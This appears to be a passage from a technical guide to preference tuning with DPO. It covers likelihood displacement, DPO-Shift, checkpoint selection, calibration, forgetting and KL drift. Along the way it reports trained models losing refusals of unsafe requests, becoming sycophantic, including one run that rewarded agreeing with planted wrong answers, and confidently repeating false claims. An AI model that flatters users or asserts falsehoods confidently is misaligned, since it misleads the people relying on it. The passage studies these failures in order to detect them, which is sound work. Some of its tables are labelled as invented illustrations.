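There is less evidence of harm, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still illustrates the danger with a Gemma-2B-IT response from the 2024 refusal experiment. The best recent evidence comes from the GroupDPO sweeps on Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, in which some losses ruined the model unless they included a likelihood term.

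Researchers also disagree about what causes displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. This raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and hardly changed most others. But one step on the whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses. The researchers attribute this to similarities between responses in different pairs, which cause an update for one pair to affect responses in others.

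This is consistent with the findings of Razin and colleagues, who showed that a single pair can cause displacement if its responses are similar. Their theory also allows additional pairs to make the fall worse. A developer therefore can't rule out displacement by checking each pair separately.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every response and concentrates it on the one that was already most likely. That would be harmless if the most likely response were good. In the "No" over "Never" runs, though, the word that gained probability early in training had the opposite meaning, so a response's starting probability isn't the only thing that determines whether it gains.

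### Why some fall is expected

*From r to Q∗* (2024) argues that chosen responses should lose probability when the reference policy was trained on them. The argument starts from an identity. Averaged over the reference policy's own samples,

average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is zero when training starts and negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier example, where tuning raises the share of direct answers from 50% to 80%, the average is −0.22 nats, even though the policy has improved. If SFT on the chosen responses has made them typical of the reference's samples, their average log-ratio must also fall.

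An experiment on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fits this account. When SFT on the chosen responses preceded DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

Rafailov and colleagues compared the win rate in their Pythia runs with how far the implicit reward of held-out chosen responses fell. As the fall grew, the win rate first rose and then dropped. They conclude that some decline in implicit reward is necessary for improvement. However, the data show only that the decline and the improvement occurred together in runs that began with SFT on the chosen responses.

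The identity covers the chosen responses only if they resemble typical samples from the reference, so work cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* goes too far in calling the fall in their probability inevitable. In the refusal experiment, both responses in each pair came from the starting model, so only their combined average had to fall. The chosen refusals could have gained probability while the rejected responses lost more. Displacement also doesn't require prior SFT, since Razin and colleagues found it in base models too.

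### What the remedies change

**Choosing pairs whose responses differ more** changes the direction of the update. For refusals, a developer can do this without computing CHES by dropping pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. Razin and colleagues found that training on either kind of pair alone was enough to lower the refusal rate. Filtering is less suitable when the model is meant to learn a small difference, such as leaving out one sentence of padding, because the responses in useful pairs are then similar by design. CHES scores depend on the model's embeddings, so a developer who filters by them needs to recompute them for each new model.

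**A likelihood term** distinguishes the two outcomes in the train example, because the SFT loss −log π(A) is 0.22 when A has 80% probability and 1.61 when it has 20%. The term penalizes lowering the probability of the chosen response, but it doesn't identify which of the other responses are bad.

**A reduced weight on the rejected response** makes it costly to lower both responses together. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a weight w, usually below one:

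L = − log σ( β · log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − w · β · log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 10 nats, the ordinary DPO loss doesn't change. If the rejected response's log-probability is multiplied by w = 0.9, the gap shrinks by 1 nat and the loss rises. However, lowering w weakens the contrast between the responses, and the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

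Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback. With w = 0.95, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. This is a difference of about 1.4 nats per token, so the method clearly reduced displacement. The effect on quality was mixed. These are scores on MT-Bench, a chat test, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Weight on the rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
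|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 during training | 6.52 | 7.04 |

No fixed weight beat DPO on Qwen. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO. However, the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to reward responses close to it, which favours a method that keeps the chosen responses likely. The weight also has to stay at or below one, since Llama 3 soon produced unreadable text with w = 1.05.

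**Fresh samples** from the updated policy add the responses that gained probability to the pairs, so a judge can mark the bad ones as rejected, as in the earlier two-round example. Samples taken before training are not enough, since the refusal pairs came from the model at that stage and still caused the damage.

Kim, Bai and colleagues tested a version of this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They replaced the chosen responses with the highest-scoring samples from the reference model, trained, and then repeated this with samples from the new policy. The final model beat ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons. The gain could come from the higher quality of the chosen responses, so it isn't direct evidence that fresh samples reduce displacement.

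### A check during training

The gap between the two implicit rewards looks the same in both outcomes of the train example, so watching the gap alone isn't enough. A developer can find displacement, and judge whether it matters, as follows:

1. Set aside a few hundred training pairs and as many held-out pairs. At each checkpoint, log the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses separately, both in total and per token. Save several checkpoints early in the run.
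2. If the chosen responses' log-probability falls, sample new answers to the same prompts from the current policy.
3. Compute each new answer's log-ratio of policy to reference probability, and read those with the highest values per token first. These are the answers that training has favoured most.
4. Sort the answers into those as good as the chosen response and those that are worse, and compare the shares with a sample from the SFT model.

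Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability is harmful depends on what the model says instead. A drop of 20 nats makes a 100-token refusal about 500 million times less likely, but the model may still be refusing in other words. If the new answers are as good as the chosen ones, training can continue. If unsafe or wrong answers have become more common, the developer should return to the last good checkpoint and look first for pairs whose two responses are nearly the same.

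## Evaluating a run and finding the cause of a failure

A preference-tuning run produces a series of checkpoints, and the last one is often not the best. A developer has to measure several properties of the answers to choose a checkpoint and to learn what to change if none is good enough. Failures caused by the preference pairs can look the same as failures caused by too much drift, so finding the cause can require training again with only one of the two changed.

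### What to measure at each checkpoint

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | A judge that played no part in training compares new answers with the SFT model's | Whether the answers improved or only the trained score did |
| KL divergence | Measure it on newly sampled answers, per answer and per token | How far the policy has moved |
| Response length | Record the average and the spread in tokens | Padding, or answers that stop too early |
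| Variety | Sample ten answers per prompt with the same sampling settings and count how many differ in content | Collapse onto a few answers |
| Factual accuracy | Ask questions with known answers and record the model's confidence | False claims, especially confident ones |
| Refusals | Send unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe | Lost safety training, or needless refusals |
| Untouched tasks | Test skills that the preference data never covered, such as other languages or tool use | Forgetting |

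KL divergence can't replace the other rows. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) show in *SAFE-DRIFT* that drift can raise the probability of any set of bad outputs, such as toxic replies, by at most √(KL/2) on average. At 0.02 nats, that limit is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, which a long answer can easily reach, it is 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any increase.

A few familiar benchmarks aren't enough either. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tracked 52 measures on models before and after further training. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and 0.7% on IFEval, but its scores in other languages fell by 16.4%.

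### Choosing among five checkpoints

Suppose a judge compares each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts, and the developer also asks 2,000 factual questions, of which the SFT model answered 70% correctly. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| KL (nats) | Win rate | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 5 | 58% | 70% |
| 10 | 61% | 69% |
| 20 | 60% | 66% |
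| 40 | 57% | 61% |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 60% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the developer can't tell 58%, 61% and 60% apart. Even the 57% at 40 nats is only 1.3 standard errors below the 61%, so the developer could justify choosing any of the last four checkpoints on win rate alone.

The difference in factual accuracy between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall from 70% to 66% is probably real and the fall to 61% certainly is. The checkpoints at 20 and 40 nats are therefore less accurate than the one at 10 and have no proven benefit over it.

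That leaves 5 and 10 nats, which differ by 3 points in win rate and 1 point in accuracy, both well within the error. The 5-nat checkpoint is the safer default because it has fewer changes that the tests might have missed. If 3 points of win rate would matter to users, more judgements can show whether the difference is real. For a 3-point gap to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint needs about 2,100 comparisons on separate prompts, or about 900 on the same prompts if the two checkpoints get the same verdict on 80% of them.

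The highest measured win rate also tends to be an overestimate. If the three middle checkpoints were equally good, the highest of their measured rates would overstate the true one by nearly 2 points on average. The developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

Before looking at the results, it helps to set limits, such as a drop of at most 2 points in accuracy and no drop in refusals of unsafe requests. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to excuse a loss in the checkpoint with the best win rate.

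Different measures can also get worse at different times. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate checkpoints of models finetuned on mathematics and code. Under SFT, sycophancy sometimes got worse early and then partly recovered. One 3-billion-parameter model's IFEval score kept falling, from 7.4 points below its starting value at the first checkpoint to 11.8 below at the last, so stopping early would have limited the loss but not avoided it.

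### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, its confidence is 20 points too high, and a program that sends low-confidence answers to a person for review will let too many errors through.

Preference tuning can raise confidence without adding knowledge. Suppose the SFT model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first has a reward 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 92% of the time. The model has lost variety if the answers are equally good, but if they are competing factual claims, it has become much more certain because of a slight preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this "preference collapse" and attributes poor calibration to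 it.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models with their finished chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The count rose from 38 in the pretrained model to 596 in the chat version for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3 8B. When they sampled ten more answers to each question with such an error, the chat models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Asking again and looking for disagreement would therefore miss most of these errors.

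These comparisons include every stage after pretraining, so they don't show how much preference tuning contributed. A narrower experiment in the same work suggests that DPO contributes to confident errors. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for several passes and capped how far the loss could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses. The model made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO, without lower scores on general reasoning tests.

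Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3 4B on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. They argue that SFT fits how often each answer occurs in the data, whereas DPO fits only the relative odds of two responses. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so SFT's improvement may not carry over to new subjects.

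*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that RLHF can harm calibration even when accuracy improves, so accuracy scores alone won't reveal the problem.

### How much a model forgets

Thede and colleagues also compared how much SFT and DPO reduce a model's performance outside its new subject. They trained seven chat models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general data and either legal or medical data. Compared with the starting models, DPO lowered scores by 2% to 3% on average, while SFT lowered them by almost 13%. Applying DPO after SFT recovered some of the losses. For the Llama models, instruction following was 13.5% below its starting level after SFT and 1.7% below after DPO.

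The average loss from DPO was small, but some losses were larger. Knowledge scores hardly changed, but scores in other languages fell by about 9% for some models, and the Llama models refused 7.1% fewer unsafe requests. Some of the measured changes may be welcome, since this framework counts shorter answers as forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that drift itself predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using SFT or GRPO with many different settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO had forgotten less than those trained with SFT. They had also drifted less from the starting model, even though the GRPO training had no KL penalty.

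The researchers studied the relationship more closely in a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A simple curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, compared with 71% for the language models. Measures of how much the small network's weights had changed explained at most 58%.

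This result uses KL(π_ref ‖ π), averaged over the starting model's outputs. RLHF usually penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over the policy's outputs. That divergence did almost as well in the small task, at 93%. Both use inputs from the new task, so a developer can measure the drift without knowing which old skills are at risk.

The best evidence that KL matters in its own right is a further test on digits. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct labeling was closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that SimPO, trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect science answers, drifted and forgot about as much as SFT. Methods that trained on the model's own samples did better, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. These results are less favourable to fixed preference pairs than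 those of Thede and colleagues, possibly because SimPO has no reference model to limit its drift.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. Across 18 runs on two small models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between SFT on the model's own answers and SFT on a larger model's answers, the run with higher KL had more forgetting in only two of six cases.

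Their results also show why a KL limit from one task may be useless on another. A GRPO run on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL of 70.6 nats and lost nothing on other tasks. An SFT run on multiple-choice questions, with a different model, reached only 3.0 nats and lost 14 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six runs.

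### When the direction of change matters more

Two policies can drift equally far and change in different ways. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, describe the effect for a small change Δ in the model's parameters. The drift is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's outputs are to each parameter. The improvement on the task is approximately −g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the task loss. The most efficient update therefore favours parameters that help the task while barely changing other outputs.

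Suppose changing either of two parameters would reduce the task loss equally fast, but the matrix F shows that outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first. If drift is limited to 0.02 nats, the developer can change the first parameter by 0.02 or the second by 0.2. Changing the second reduces the loss ten times as much for the same drift.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by finetuning Qwen3 8B on translations while updating different parts of the network. General ability is the average score on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, and both changes are in points.

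| Parts updated | KL | Translation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| All layers, with a weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −0.3 | −23.6 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 16 | 0.22 | +5.6 | −3.4 |

No rule based on KL alone could have predicted how much performance changed in these runs. At a KL of about 0.1 nats, translation got 10 points worse in one run and 3 points better in another. At about 0.2 nats, the loss of general ability ranged from 3 to 24 points.

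The amount of change still mattered among similar updates, so the paper's subtitle overstates the results by claiming that only direction matters. When the researchers updated 16 top layers instead of 8, KL rose from 0.12 to 0.22, translation improved further and general ability fell by 3.5 points. The experiments used SFT on questions and answers, so they are evidence about finetuning in general, and the same layers may not work for preference tuning.

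KL is most useful for comparing preference-tuning checkpoints and runs that share a model, prompts and data. If runs differ in their data or in which parameters they update, equal KL doesn't suggest equal damage.

### Finding the cause with control runs

In the five-checkpoint example, the accuracy measurements are too noisy to show whether drift or faulty pairs caused the loss. Accuracy seems to hold steady and then fall once drift passes 10 nats, which would suggest a drift fault. But the measurements also fit a straight-line loss of about 0.24 points per nat, which would give 70%, 69.3%, 68.1%, 65.7% and 61%. Faulty pairs could produce such a steady loss from the start. More training is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

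Suppose the developer wants to explain the accuracy of 66% at 20 nats. In the first possible case, the chosen responses contain many false claims and the rejected ones fewer. In the second, the chosen responses are mostly accurate, but the rejected ones are more so, because the judge liked confident answers. In the third, the pairs favour neither true nor false claims, and drift has disrupted what the model knew. Four control runs might then give these invented results:

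| Run | KL (nats) | False claims in chosen responses | Judge preferred confidence | Too much drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Same data, tighter limit | 10 | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Audited data, same limit | 20 | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| SFT on chosen responses only | 20 | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Labels reversed | 20 | 73% | 73% | 66% |

**A tighter limit** helps whatever the cause of the failure, so an improvement is little evidence of which cause is responsible. Suppose 60% of chosen and 40% of rejected responses contain some unwanted feature. At the DPO optimum, doubling β has almost exactly the same effect on that feature as auditing the data to narrow the split to 55% and 45%. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT with β = 0.5, beneficial changes shrank along with harmful ones, and the average change across 112 alignment measurements was 2.3 points,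 compared with 4.7 without the penalty. A run with a tighter limit is still worth doing because it shows how much of the win rate remains. If accuracy recovers and the win rate stays near 60%, the developer can use the tighter limit without knowing the cause.

Retraining on **audited data** is the clearest test if accuracy recovers. The developer should replace the suspect pairs rather than just remove them, because a smaller dataset also means less training. Both runs should reach the same measured KL, which may require different values of β. If accuracy stays at 66%, drift becomes more likely, but the audit may have missed the fault, as filtering did with Olmo 3's sycophancy.

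**SFT on the chosen responses** tests whether those responses alone are enough to cause the problem. If accuracy holds, the developer can stop rewriting them and examine how they differ from the rejected ones, or check for likelihood displacement. If accuracy falls, the result is harder to interpret, because SFT tends to cause more forgetting than DPO even on sound data.

**Reversed labels** test whether the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses caused the failure, as in the Olmo 3 experiments. A rise above the SFT model's 70% after training on reversed labels would suggest that it did, while the same fall as before would suggest a different cause. Neither result is reliable evidence if the reversed run has damaged the model in general.

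### When data and drift can't be separated

Sometimes the failure needs both a fault in the data and a loose limit. The developer can check by combining the changes:

| | Original data | Audited data |
|---|---|---|
| Loose limit | 66% | 69% |
| Tight limit | 69% | 70% |

Either change recovers three of the four lost points, so attributing the failure to one cause would be arbitrary. Repairing the data first usually makes sense, because a tighter limit also reduces what the model learns from the good pairs. If an audit doesn't find the fault in the data, tightening the limit is the practical choice.

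Random variation between runs can also hide a real effect. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs that differ only in their random seed, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 4-point effect is easy to mistake for chance. Averaging four runs of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.4 points.

A control run can also be too short to show a real effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers, alongside a neutral SFT run. Calibration got worse under the faulty reward, but the difference was not statistically significant at that amount of training, even though the fault was deliberate. A developer who sees no difference in a short control run should extend both runs before ruling out the data.
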